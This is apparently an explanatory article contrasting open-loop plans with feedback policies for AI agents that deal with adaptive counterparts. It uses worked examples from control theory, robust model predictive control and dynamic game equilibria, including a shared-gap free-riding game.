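# Open-loop plans and feedback policies for AI agents facing adaptive counterparts

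## What is the difference between an open-loop plan and a feedback policy?

An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions that an agent fixes at the start and carries out whatever happens. A feedback policy is a rule that chooses each action based on what the agent observes at the time. Both terms come from control engineering, where the usual example is heating. A boiler on a timer runs for the same two hours on mild and freezing evenings, while a thermostat measures the room's temperature and switches the boiler on or off accordingly. The loop is the link from the result of one action to the choice of the next, and it is open with a timer because the room's temperature doesn't affect when the boiler runs.

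Control engineers mostly applied these terms to machines subject to friction, weather and other disturbances. Game theorists adopted the same terms for situations with several decision-makers, such as firms that draw on one mineral deposit or cars that race for the same corner. Designers of AI agents now face the same choice. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, such as a language model that negotiates a purchase by e-mail. The people and programs it deals with often adjust to what it does, and how they adjust largely determines whether the agent should fix its actions beforehand, respond as it goes or keep making new plans.

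### States, actions and observations

The state of a system is a summary of its past that holds everything relevant for later decisions. An action is what the agent chooses at each step, and a transition rule gives the state that follows. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* (2015) illustrates this with a shop's inventory. The state xₖ is the stock on hand in period k, the action uₖ is the quantity the shop orders, and wₖ is customer demand, which nobody knows in advance:

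xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ − wₖ

An open-loop plan for ten weeks is a list of ten order quantities, such as forty units every Monday, that can depend only on the stock in the first week. A feedback policy is a function for each week, uₖ = μₖ(xₖ), that sets the order uₖ based on that week's stock xₖ. One example is "order enough to bring the stock up to sixty". The policy takes more work to specify because it must give an order for every possible stock level, including many that never occur. Russo (2023), in *Course Notes On Dynamic Optimization*, calls it "a contingent plan".

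An observation is what the agent perceives of the state, which may be only part of it. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes this with a perception function, which maps the state of the world to what the agent observes. A poker player, for example, sees only her own cards and the bets, and has to act on those. Much of the theory assumes that the agent observes the full state, like a chess player who sees the whole board.

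A sheet of driving directions written out at home ("left at the church, then second right") is an open-loop plan, and it is of little use after one wrong turn or closed road. A driver with a live map chooses at each junction based on where she is and how the traffic is moving, so she can still find her way after a wrong turn. The app usually computes a full route to the destination, the driver follows the first stretch, and the app then computes a full route again from her new position. This is re-planning, in which the agent makes a whole plan each time but executes only its beginning. A driver can also respond to her position without ever having a route, by following the signposts for Lyon at every junction.

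Suppose a purchasing agent has to buy 500 office chairs. With an open-loop plan, it fixes its offers before sending the first message: €80 a chair, then €85, €90 and finally €95. If the supplier answers the first offer with "we could do 78 if you pay in advance", the agent still offers €85. With a feedback policy, the agent reads each reply before making its next offer, so it accepts the €78. However, the supplier can also influence this agent by inventing a rival buyer who has offered €93, which would have no effect on the scripted offers.

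### Responding is one thing, revising another

Textbooks tend to combine the question of whether an agent's actions depend on what it observes with the question of whether the agent can change its mind. Russo defines open-loop decisions as ones fixed beforehand that "cannot be modified during the selling season", and closed-loop decisions as ones made in sequence, at the last possible moment. DTU Compute's *Lecture 2* (2025) similarly distinguishes choosing all actions at the start from choosing each of them "last-minute". Combining the two questions does no harm in most control problems, but it hides an important distinction when the agent faces a counterpart.

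Whether a player's actions depend on what happens and whether she has committed to a plan are separate questions, as a two-game chess match in the MIT slides shows. In each game a player can choose a timid style, which draws or loses, or a bold style, which wins or loses. One possible policy is to play timidly if and only if ahead. The player could write down that rule the night before and promise her trainer to follow it. Her actions would depend on the score, but her choice of rule would already be fixed. Conversely, a purchasing agent may have a scripted list of offers that it can overwrite at any moment. There are therefore four combinations, which the chair purchase can illustrate.

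| | The agent cannot revise its decision | The agent can revise its decision |
|---|---|---|
| Actions set in advance | Binding plan: the agent submits all four offers to a platform that releases one a day and accepts no changes | Revisable plan: the four offers wait in a file, and the agent may rewrite the remaining ones after any reply |
| Actions depend on observations | Binding rule: the agent locks a formula into the platform, by which each offer lies halfway between its own last offer and the supplier's last price | Revisable rule: the agent uses the same formula but may replace it between rounds |

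The left-hand column contains agents that commit themselves. Commitment is a matter of degree, since an agent may bind itself for a day or for a year. In *Oligopoly Extraction of a Nonrenewable Common Property Resource*, Reinganum and Stokey (1981) treated the length of the commitment period as a central choice in modelling firms that deplete a shared deposit. An agent that re-plans belongs in the upper right-hand cell, but it also has a commitment period, which is the part of each plan it executes before planning again.

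If nobody else reacts to it, the freedom to revise a plan does not leave a competent agent worse off, because the agent can always carry on as before. But a supplier who knows that the buyer cannot go above €90 may settle for €90, when the same supplier would have held out for more against a buyer who only intended to stop there. The inability to revise helps the buyer only if the supplier knows about it.

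### Four kinds of counterpart

A counterpart is any other decision-maker whose actions affect the agent's result. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues use "opponent" in this neutral sense, for partners as well as rivals. When there is a counterpart, the agent's best action depends on the counterpart's habits as well as the visible situation. *MAGE* (2026), which trains language agents to adapt to different opponents, gives an example from Kuhn poker, a simple poker game played with one jack, one queen and one king. The agent holds the queen and the opponent bets. Calling wins only if the opponent is bluffing with the jack. If the entry stake and the bet are one chip each, folding loses one chip, while calling wins or loses two. Calling is therefore better when the chance that the opponent holds the jack is above one quarter. For an opponent who always bets with the king, the chance is above one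 quarter if they also bet with the jack more than a third of the time.

Some counterparts do not respond to what the agent does, even if their behaviour is unpredictable. When the agent is a shop, customers who each want one chair are an example. Another is the weakest opponent in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), a program that picks its moves at random.

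Other counterparts react by a fixed rule, like sales software that cuts its price by two per cent after every refusal. The agent's actions now affect what the counterpart does, but in a regular way. An agent that knows the rule can include it in the transition rule of its own problem, alongside demand and stock, and the problem then becomes mathematically one with a single decision-maker. An agent that doesn't know the rule can learn it, because the rule doesn't change while the agent is learning.

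That last assurance no longer holds when the counterpart learns over repeated encounters. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call the result non-stationarity: each side tries to learn a best response to the other, and "the learning target moves". In fictitious play, a classic learning method, a player responds to the average of what the other has done so far. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) applies this method to language models. In every round, the model receives a summary of the opponent's average past policy and writes a new policy to beat it. A trick that works against such a player becomes part of the record it uses to choose later replies.

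Finally, a counterpart may act now on what it expects the agent to do later. A supplier who works out that the buyer's budget expires on Friday will refuse every offer on Wednesday, without having seen the buyer concede. The strongest programmed opponent in the self-play experiments does this mechanically, using Monte Carlo tree search to play out up to a thousand possible continuations of the game before it chooses a move.

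The last three kinds count as adaptive counterparts. The kinds are not sharply separated. A tree-search program, for example, can also be described as a complicated fixed rule from board positions to moves, and an agent with unlimited games to study it could treat it that way. In practice, the right description depends on what the agent can find out in the encounters it has. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms along similar lines, by how they cope with a changing opponent. Their categories range from algorithms that ignore the change or forget old data to those with a "theory of mind", which allow for an opponent that is reasoning about them. There is less evidence on how language agents deal with counterparts that adapt than with those that don't. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations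 commonly relied on fixed settings or reported only a final score, which reveals little about whether modeling an adaptive opponent changes how an agent plays.

### Games, equilibria and who sees what

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to them, their objectives and what each player knows when it acts. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, both sides can gain or lose together. Most negotiations are general-sum, since buyer and supplier both do badly if a worthwhile deal fails.

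Hespanha's textbook chapter *Noncooperative Games* uses a rope-pulling contest to explain open-loop plans and feedback policies. Two players pull a one-kilogram mass for one second, each with a force of one newton, and each chooses only the direction. If one wants the mass as far east as possible and the other as far west, the game is zero-sum, they pull in opposite directions, and the mass doesn't move. If instead the first player cares only about distance east and the second only about distance north, and each pulls straight towards its own goal, each gets half a metre. Neither can do better by changing direction if the other doesn't. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

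An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. If both players pulled north-east, each would get about 0.71 metres. But the second player could then get 0.85 by turning due north, leaving the first with 0.35, so this better arrangement is not an equilibrium. A game can also have several equilibria, or none.

Hespanha calls his general statement of Nash equilibrium a "meta definition" because it leaves open what counts as a policy. In a game played over time, that depends on the information structure, which specifies what each player observes at each moment. S K, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe the two standard cases in *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games*. Under open-loop information, players observe only the initial state, so they can only choose a plan. Under feedback information, they observe the current state at every step and can choose policies. *How Cooperation and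 Competition Arise in Regional Climate Policies* (2022) sets up the same game between world regions in both ways. Each region either makes all its decisions at time zero or sees the current state before each one.

A game can also mix open-loop and feedback players. For any pair of players at any moment, S K and colleagues distinguish mutual observation, no observation, and observation by one side only. The chair buyer with the script and a supplier who studies every offer are a one-sided case, because a buyer that never uses the replies acts as if it never received them. Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2025) note in *More Information is Not Always Better* that problems with one decision-maker do not need this extra specification of who observes whom. In general-sum games, the open-loop and feedback equilibria often differ greatly.

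Control engineers use "closed-loop" and "feedback" interchangeably, but some game theorists do not. Staňková and De Schutter (2011), in *Stackelberg Equilibria for Discrete-Time Dynamic Games*, separate three structures: an open-loop player knows the first state x₁, a feedback player knows the current state xₖ, and a closed-loop player knows every state from x₁ to xₖ. Basar (2024) also writes closed-loop policies as functions of all the states so far. The usage remains unsettled, since *Quantitative comparison of closed- and open-loop linear-quadratic N-player differential games* (2026) applies "closed-loop" to policies that depend only on the current state.

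Suppose a supplier refuses to serve a buyer because of an insulting offer last March, although the offer had no effect on stock, costs or prices. That strategy depends on history and not on the present situation. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, study Markov strategies, which exclude such grudges because they depend only on past events that still affect payoffs. How much these strategies exclude depends on what goes into the state. If the supplier is learning from the buyer's earlier offers, those offers still affect what the buyer will have to pay, so a well-chosen state includes them. In what follows, "feedback policy" and "closed-loop" refer to rules that use the current observation, and "history-dependent" refers to rules that use the whole past.

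## How much does feedback help when nothing responds to the agent?

When nothing responds to the agent, its best feedback policy is always at least as good as its best open-loop plan. The reason is that every plan is also a policy, one that gives the same action whatever the agent observes. Mayne (2015), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, accordingly calls a plan a "degenerate policy". An agent that searches through all policies has therefore searched through all plans as well, and a wider choice can't make the best option worse:

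lowest expected cost over all policies ≤ lowest expected cost over all plans

The inequality is guaranteed to hold only if observing does not itself reduce the agent's payoff. A shop that closes for a day to count its stock may lose more in sales than it gains from better orders. The agent must also make the best possible use of what it observes, and in most cases where feedback does harm, it fails to do this.

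The chess match from the MIT OpenCourseWare slides illustrates how large the gain can be. Suppose a player wins 45% of games when she plays boldly and loses the rest. When she plays timidly, she draws 90% and loses the rest. A tied match goes to sudden death, where she has to play boldly. If she must choose her style for both games in advance, her best chance of winning the match is 42.5%, which she gets by playing boldly twice. If she plays timidly when ahead and boldly otherwise, her chance is 53.7%. She is the favourite to win the match despite being the weaker player in every game, only because she can look at the score before the second game.

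Feedback doesn't help when the agent has an exact model and nothing is random. The agent can run its best policy through the model, write down the actions and then execute them in order, which takes it through the same states. In the words of the DTU Compute lecture, there is "no advantage in delaying choice". Engineers sometimes create these conditions on purpose. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes production lines where every element arrives exactly when and where it should, although even there a welding robot often needs feedback to be precise enough.

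When a plan and a policy perform equally well, the plan takes much less computation to find. With ten possible states, ten actions and four steps, there are 10⁴ plans but 10³¹ policies, because each of the last three steps of a policy needs one of the 10¹⁰ rules that assign an action to each state.

### A position that drifts

A small example shows what happens once there are disturbances. An agent wants to keep a position x at zero. At each step k it chooses a correction uₖ, and a disturbance wₖ somewhere between −1 and 1 also moves the position:

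xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ + wₖ, with x₀ = 0

The best plan is to do nothing, since the agent has no reason to expect a push in either direction. But if all ten disturbances push the same way, the position is off by 10 after ten steps. No other plan has a better worst case, because a net correction in either direction adds to the error when the disturbances all push that way.

The feedback rule uₖ = −xₖ cancels the error the agent sees at each step. Substituting it into the equation gives xₖ₊₁ = wₖ, so only the latest disturbance remains and the error stays at or below 1 however long the task lasts.

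The difference is greater if errors grow by themselves, as they do when someone balances a broom on a fingertip. Let the state grow by a factor of 1.2 at each step:

xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ + wₖ

The first disturbance now has nine steps to grow, so the plan's worst error after ten steps is 1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2⁹, or about 26. The rule uₖ = −1.2xₖ still keeps the error within 1.

Random disturbances cause the plan less error than worst-case ones because they partly cancel. If they are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², their variances add. After ten steps, the plan's error has a variance of 10σ² and a typical size of 3.2σ, while the rule's error has a typical size of σ. In the growing system, each variance is multiplied by 1.2² = 1.44 per step, so the plan's error has a variance of about 85σ² and a typical size of 9.2σ. The plan's disadvantage therefore grows with the length of the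 task. Its typical error under random disturbances grows with the square root of the number of steps, and its worst error grows in proportion to the number of steps. In an unstable system, both grow exponentially.

Feedback can offset a disturbance only as far as the agent's actions are strong enough to do so. If each correction in the first system can be at most 0.5, ten pushes of +1 leave the agent at 5.5 even with its feedback rule, which is still better than the 10 it would reach without corrections.

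### Planning for the worst case

In the drift example a good rule was easy to guess. In a chemical plant with hundreds of variables it isn't, and many plants use model predictive control (MPC) instead. This is the engineers' form of re-planning, in which the controller plans N steps ahead with a model and executes only the first. To protect the plant against disturbances, the "min-max" version looks for the sequence with the least bad worst case:

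min over (u₀, …, u_N₋₁) of max over (w₀, …, w_N₋₁) of the total cost

This is too cautious. Suppose the drifting agent has to stay within 5 units of zero for ten steps. Under any sequence, the disturbances could carry it at least 6 units away by the sixth step, so it finds no safe sequence. In the growing system, no sequence is safe beyond the third step. Yet the simple feedback rules keep the error from exceeding 1.

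Even when a safe sequence exists, it can require a much larger margin than feedback does. If a vehicle with the same drift has to stop as close as possible to a wall without touching it, a ten-step sequence must aim ten units short, in case every disturbance pushes towards the wall. A vehicle that corrects its position at every step needs to aim only one unit short.

The calculation goes wrong because it assumes that the agent will not respond to ten pushes in the same direction. In fact, even the controller doing the calculation will measure the state and solve the problem again after one step. *Decentralized Data-Enabled Predictive Control for Power System Oscillation Damping* (2019) points out that a min-max method for steadying power grids has this flaw, because it "ignores the feedback (recourse)" that repeated solving brings. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2004), in *Feedback min-max model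 predictive control using a single linear program*, write that the open-loop version often severely underestimates what the system can safely do.

The cure is to optimise over rules:

min over π of max over (w₀, …, w_N₋₁) of the total cost, where π = {u₀, μ₁(·), …, μ_N₋₁(·)}

The first element of π is a single action, because the agent already knows the current state, and the later elements are feedback rules. In the open-loop problem, the worst disturbances come after the agent has fixed all its actions. In the feedback problem, the agent sees the effect of earlier disturbances before each action, so the calculation accounts for the corrections it will make. *MPC Solutions and Stability of the Disturbance Attenuation Regulator* (Rawlings and Mannini, 2025) contrasts the min-max problem, which "requires feedback to achieve reasonable performance", with the disturbance-free problem, for which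 a controller can safely compute the whole sequence of actions at once.

The difficulty is that there are infinitely many functions to choose from. In *Robust Dynamic Optimization*, Diehl calls the exact problem impossible to solve numerically. Engineers use two main workarounds.

One way is to allow only simple rules, most often uₖ = Kxₖ + vₖ. The matrix K sets how strongly the controller reacts to the state, and with K fixed, the optimiser chooses only the numbers vₖ. In the drift example, K = −1 gives xₖ₊₁ = vₖ + wₖ, so the predicted spread stays at ±1 instead of widening with each step. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that optimising K as well makes the problem highly non-convex, which makes the best solution hard to find. Letting actions depend linearly on past disturbances gives an equivalent problem that is convex but has more variables.

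Kerrigan and Maciejowski take the other way, which works for linear systems with convex costs. In such systems it is enough to guard against the extreme disturbance sequences, which in the drift example are those where every disturbance is either +1 or −1. The optimiser assigns a separate list of actions to each extreme sequence. Under a causality constraint, two sequences that are identical up to step k must have identical actions up to step k, because the agent can't yet tell them apart. With a suitable cost function, the whole task becomes a single linear program, which computers solve routinely. However, the number of extreme sequences doubles with every step of the drift example and reaches 1,024 after ten.

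Mayne doubts that these methods suit the process industries. He estimates that guarding a modest plant, with about 150 state variables and 50 inputs, against a realistic sample of disturbances would take roughly 100,000 constraints, which the controller would have to handle again at every step. Plant operators also want a forecast of how the process will behave, and the open-loop version's forecast is no use to them because it leaves out future corrections.

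In Mayne's alternative, the controller plans a central path as if there were no disturbances, but with tighter limits than the real ones, and a feedback rule pulls the system back towards that path. In the drift example, the agent would plan to stay within 4 units of zero and the rule would keep it within 1 unit of the plan, so it would always stay within the real limit of 5. Mayne's scheme for nonlinear plants still has to solve a hard problem to find the tighter limits, but only once, before the plant starts running.

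### What a bit of information is worth

There is a general limit on what any feedback policy can gain. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure uncertainty about the state by its entropy H, in bits. A coin that has landed out of sight has an entropy of one bit, and a coin in plain view has none. They proved that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

A feedback controller can reduce entropy by at most the largest reduction possible without observing, plus the mutual information I(X;C), the number of bits that the controller C has learned about the state X. Each bit of observation therefore removes at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what the best open-loop control could remove.

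Their simplest example is a hidden switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't make the switch's position any more certain. Looking gives it one bit of information, which is enough to make sure the switch ends up off. But if the controller also had a reset button that turned the switch off from either position, it wouldn't need to look.

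Touchette and Lloyd also apply the bound to chaotic systems, in which small differences grow. The same reasoning applies to the drifting position that grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step. Its entropy rises by log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26 bits, per step even without new disturbances, so a controller needs at least that much new information per step to keep uncertainty about the position from growing.

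Low entropy is not the same as good performance, because an agent can be quite certain that it is in the wrong place. Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, therefore looked for a limit on cost, and proved that

J_plan − J_policy ≤ ρ(I)

Here J_plan is the expected cost of the best plan, J_policy is the expected cost of any feedback policy, and I is the mutual information between the states and the policy's actions. The function ρ never decreases as I grows, and it is zero when I is zero. In this general form, the result shows little more than that a policy can't beat the best plan unless its actions depend on the state. Under stronger assumptions, Bania shows that the gain from feedback is at most proportional to I, with a constant that depends on the problem.

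The bound is more informative in Bania's one-step example. An agent starts at an unknown position x, reads it with a noisy sensor, and makes one correction to get as close to zero as possible. Its mean squared error can't be lower than J_plan/4ᴵ, with I in bits, so one bit of information can at best halve the typical error. The best policy here reaches that limit. In general, though, a sensor may supply many bits that are irrelevant to the task.

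### Observations that come too late

So far the agent has acted on the current state. Suppose that it applies the same rule to an observation that is one step old, so that uₖ = −xₖ₋₁. A shopkeeper does something similar if he orders on the basis of last week's stock count and forgets the order he has already placed. The drift equation becomes

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − xₖ₋₁ + wₖ

After a single push of +1 and no further disturbance, the position cycles through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and repeats indefinitely. The agent sees the error late, so it keeps correcting after the error has gone and creates a new error in the opposite direction.

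If the observation is two steps old, the oscillation grows. The same single push now gives 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4 and so on. Substituting xₖ = zᵏ into xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − xₖ₋₂ gives z³ − z² + 1 = 0. The largest solutions have a magnitude of about 1.15, so the swings grow by about 15% per step.

The table compares the different rules after ten steps of the original drift example, with growth factor 1.

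| What the agent does | Largest possible error | Variance with random disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the best plan (no action) | 10 | 10σ² |
| Cancels the current error | 1 | σ² |
| Cancels the error of one step ago | 7 | 7σ² |
| Cancels the error of two steps ago | 13 | 23σ² |
| Cancels a quarter of the error of one step ago | just under 4 | 3σ² |
| Cancels the error of one step ago, allowing for its own last action | 2 | 2σ² |
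| Cancels the error of two steps ago, allowing for its own last two actions | 3 | 3σ² |

With an observation two steps old, naive feedback is worse than doing nothing. But an agent that keeps track of its own corrections can add those it has made since the observation to the old position and cancel the total: uₖ = −(xₖ₋₁ + uₖ₋₁) for a delay of one step. The only remaining error comes from disturbances it couldn't have seen yet. An agent that doesn't keep track of its actions can at least react more weakly, by cancelling only a fraction of the observed error. The oscillation dies down if that fraction is below 1 for a delay of one step, or below about 0.62 for a delay of two.

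Whether a delay is long depends on how often the agent acts. In the drone that Gammelli and colleagues describe, the flight controller runs about 200 times a second, while the three-dimensional map updates about twice a second. If the controller steered by the map alone, its information could be 100 control steps old, but it uses motion sensors that report up to 1,000 times a second.

### Noisy sensors and wrong models

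Noise has a similar effect to delay, because the agent again corrects errors that aren't there. In Bania's one-step example, suppose the true position has a variance of 1 and the sensor noise has a variance of 4. Doing nothing gives a mean squared error of 1. An agent that cancels the full reading removes the original error but adds the sensor's, for a mean squared error of 4. The best policy cancels only a fifth of the reading and achieves 0.8, so even a sensor this poor helps a little if the agent makes a small enough correction.

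Noisy feedback looks better over many steps, because the plan's error keeps accumulating. If the sensor noise in the drift example has a variance of 4σ², cancelling each reading gives an error variance of 5σ² at every step. The plan does better than this for the first four steps and worse from the sixth. A Kalman filter, which weighs each new reading against a prediction from earlier readings and actions, keeps the variance below about 2.6σ² throughout.

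The agent may also be wrong about what its own actions do. If each correction in the drift example is b times as strong as the agent believes, the rule uₖ = −xₖ gives xₖ₊₁ = (1 − b)xₖ + wₖ. At b = 1.5 the agent overshoots, but the error still shrinks. At b = 2 each correction reverses the error's sign without changing its size, and above 2 the swings grow. If the agent has the direction wrong, with b = −1, every correction doubles the error.

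An agent can take its uncertainty about b into account. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated a two-step problem like this and averaged each result over 10,000 runs. One controller treated its best estimate of b as the truth. In one case it chose a first action of 5.30 and had an average cost of 17.2, while the best first action was 2.46, with a cost of 12.5. The smaller action did better because a larger action through an unknown b adds more uncertainty. In another case the best estimate of b was zero, so the controller did nothing in the first step, learned nothing about b, and had a cost of 24.1. The best first action, 1.67, reduced the cost to 17.6, largely because its effect revealed b in time for the second step.

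These simple rules at least tolerate fairly large errors in the model, whereas an optimal controller may tolerate hardly any. The standard design for linear systems with noisy sensors is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, in which a Kalman filter estimates the state and a linear rule acts on the estimate. When the agent observes the full state exactly and needs no filter, the optimal rule keeps the system stable even if its actions are up to twice as strong as the model assumes. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no such safety margin is guaranteed once the filter is part of the loop, so even a very small model error can make some LQG-controlled systems unstable.

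Doyle's proof is a counterexample, an unstable system with two state variables. Let q be the weight that the designer gives to errors relative to control effort, and σ the strength of the disturbances. The optimal controller loses stability as soon as its actions are stronger than the model assumes by more than a fraction 1/(df), where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

With q = σ = 60, both f and d equal 10, so an error of just over 1% is enough. Although each of these controllers is optimal for its model, the tolerance is only about 6% at the smallest values of q and σ, and it approaches zero as they grow.

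Doyle's result shows that an LQG controller can be fragile, not that all of them are, and he concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design. He suggested that adding fictitious noise when designing the filter might help. The controller would then perform slightly worse on the model but might be much safer in reality. The counterexample doesn't favour fixed plans, because its system is unstable and a fixed plan would fail there too. But Doyle adds, without printing an example, that stable systems with equally small margins are easy to construct. In such a system, a fixed plan would leave the error bounded, while a feedback controller with a slightly wrong model could make it grow without limit.

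## What changes when the other party also plans ahead?

The best policy is at least as good as the best plan when the rest of the world behaves the same way under both. A counterpart that plans ahead behaves differently, because it works out how the agent will respond to each of its possible actions and picks the one that suits it best. Switching from a plan to a policy therefore changes what the counterpart does, and that change can hurt the agent more than responding to its observations helps it.

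### Open-loop and feedback equilibria

Game theorists study this with two versions of Nash equilibrium. In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, each player chooses a whole plan at the start. Let J₁(u₁, u₂) be player 1's total cost when the players carry out the plans u₁ and u₂, and let J₂(u₁, u₂) be player 2's. The plans u₁* and u₂* form an equilibrium if

J₁(u₁*, u₂*) ≤ J₁(u₁, u₂*) for every plan u₁, and

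J₂(u₁*, u₂*) ≤ J₂(u₁*, u₂) for every plan u₂

In a feedback Nash equilibrium, each player chooses a policy. Let J₁(t, x; π₁, π₂) be player 1's cost from time t onwards, starting in state x. The policies π₁* and π₂* must satisfy

J₁(t, x; π₁*, π₂*) ≤ J₁(t, x; π₁, π₂*) for every policy π₁, every time t and every state x

and the same must hold for player 2.

In the open-loop version, a player considering a different plan can take the other's actions as given. In the feedback version, a different action leads to a different state, where the other player's policy may prescribe a different action. A feedback equilibrium must also hold from states that the players never reach in equilibrium. Başar and Zhu (2011), in *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games*, call an equilibrium that meets this condition strongly time-consistent. Open-loop equilibria are time-consistent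 in a weaker sense. The rest of the plans are still in equilibrium as long as everyone has followed them so far, but usually not after a deviation.

Equilibrium policies must form an equilibrium from every state. If they had to do so only from the initial state, any pair of equilibrium plans would also qualify, because every plan counts as a policy and a player gains nothing by watching the state when its counterpart ignores it. From most other states, such a pair fails because at least one player would want to depart from its plan.

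The equations for the two equilibria differ by a single term. Take a game with one state variable x and one action per player, where ℓ is player 1's cost in a round and f is the transition rule. Let pₜ be the amount by which player 1's remaining cost rises per unit if the state xₜ rises slightly. In an open-loop equilibrium, this price of the state follows the rule

pₜ = ∂ℓ/∂x + pₜ₊₁ · ∂f/∂x

A higher state today costs player 1 something today, and it also makes tomorrow's state higher. In the feedback conditions that Gupta and colleagues set out, the rule becomes

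pₜ = ∂ℓ/∂x + pₜ₊₁ · ∂f/∂x + q · ∂π₂/∂x, where q = ∂ℓ/∂u₂ + pₜ₊₁ · ∂f/∂u₂

The derivative ∂π₂/∂x measures how strongly player 2's action responds to the state, and q measures how much player 1 loses from a small increase in that action. Their product is player 1's gain or loss through player 2's reaction. A player in a feedback equilibrium therefore takes into account how its action today will change the other's action tomorrow. The product is zero if player 2 doesn't react to the state, or if player 1 is indifferent to small changes in player 2's action.

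### The shared-gap game

Two agents, A and B, have two rounds to close a gap that costs both of them, like neighbours who have two evenings to clear snow from a shared drive. The gap starts at 1. A puts in efforts a₁ and a₂, B puts in b₁ and b₂, and the gap shrinks by the total:

x₁ = 1, x₂ = x₁ − a₁ − b₁, x₃ = x₂ − a₂ − b₂

Each agent's cost is the square of the final gap plus the squares of its own efforts, so A's cost is x₃² + a₁² + a₂² and B's is x₃² + b₁² + b₂².

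Suppose first that the agents minimise the sum of their costs. Increasing any one effort a slightly reduces their combined gap cost at the rate 4x₃ and raises the cost of effort at the rate 2a. These rates are equal at the optimum, so every effort is 2x₃. The four efforts add up to 8x₃, so x₃ = 1 − 8x₃, which gives x₃ = 1/9. Each agent contributes 2/9 in each round, and its total cost is 1/81 + 4/81 + 4/81 = 1/9, or about 0.111.

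If each agent instead chooses a fixed plan to minimise its own cost, the result is ordinary free riding. Each agent counts only its own benefit from a smaller gap, which is 2x₃ per unit of effort, and ignores the other's. Each agent's effort in each round then equals x₃, so x₃ = 1 − 4x₃, which gives x₃ = 1/5 and a cost of 3/25, or 0.120, per agent.

For the feedback equilibrium, one has to start from the last round. Whatever gap x₂ remains, each agent again sets its effort equal to the final gap. That gives x₃ = x₂ − 2x₃, so each agent does a third of what remains and leaves a final third undone. From that point on, each pays (x₂/3)² twice, or 2x₂²/9. In the first round, A therefore minimises

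a₁² + (2/9)(1 − a₁ − b₁)²

which gives a₁ = 2x₂/9. B does the same, so x₂ = 1 − 4x₂/9 = 9/13. Each agent contributes 2/13 in the first round and 3/13 in the second, and pays 4/169 + 9/169 + 9/169 = 22/169, or 0.130.

| | Effort in round 1 | Effort in round 2 | Final gap | Cost to each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
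| Feedback equilibrium | 0.154 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.130 |

Both agents are worse off when both can see the gap, because of the extra term. B's second effort is a third of the remaining gap, so ∂π₂/∂x = 1/3. A unit more effort from B is worth 2x₃ to A, so q = −2x₃. The weight A puts on the gap after the first round therefore falls from 2x₃ to 2x₃ − (2/3)x₃ = (4/3)x₃. A then works only two thirds as hard in the first round as in the second, because B will do a third of whatever A leaves undone.

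Starting from the open-loop equilibrium, each agent can gain by contributing less in the first round if the other will adjust in the second. Suppose B contributes 1/5 in the first round and a third of the remaining gap in the second. If A also contributes 1/5, the outcome is the same as in the open-loop equilibrium. If A instead contributes 8/55, or about 0.145, B makes up part of the difference in the second round, so A's cost falls from 0.120 to 0.116 while B's rises to 0.135. B has the same incentive to contribute less, and when both do so, each has a cost of 0.130.

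Economists know this problem from public goods such as parks and clean air. *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods* (Fershtman and Nitzan, 1991) studies a game without an end in which contributions accumulate. Free riding gets worse when people make their contributions depend on the total so far, because someone who holds back now can free ride on others' later contributions as well as their current ones.

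### More agents and more noise

In the shared-gap game, reactions matter more in a larger group, even though each member has only a small influence. With ten agents, each closes an eleventh of the remaining gap in the second round. If one agent leaves a unit of work undone in the first round, the other nine together do 9/11 of it in the second, so that agent has very little reason to do it. The cost per agent is 0.0068 in the open-loop equilibrium and 0.0124 in the feedback equilibrium, which is over 80% higher. With two agents, the difference is less than 9%.

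Başar and Zhu found the same pattern in a continuous-time game between users of a congested internet link. The queue of data at the link starts one unit above its target, and all users can bring it down by sending less. Each user's cost is the total over time of the squared excess in the queue plus the square of its own adjustment. With two users, the cost to each is 0.500 at the joint optimum, 0.530 in the open-loop equilibrium and 0.577 in the feedback equilibrium. With three users, the figures are 0.333, 0.385 and 0.447. As the number of users grows, the gap widens until the open-loop cost is about 29% below the feedback cost.

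These comparisons leave out the disturbances that make feedback useful. Suppose more snow falls or some melts between the two evenings, changing the gap by a random amount with mean zero and variance s². The agents can't know the amount in advance, and because the costs are quadratic, it doesn't change their first efforts. With fixed plans, nobody corrects the disturbance, so all of it stays in the final gap and adds s² to each agent's expected cost. In the feedback equilibrium, each agent offsets a third of the disturbance and a third remains. This adds s²/9 for the agent's effort and s²/9 for the remaining gap, or 2s²/9 in total, to each agent's expected cost.

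The feedback equilibrium is therefore better for both agents if

22/169 + 2s²/9 < 3/25 + s²

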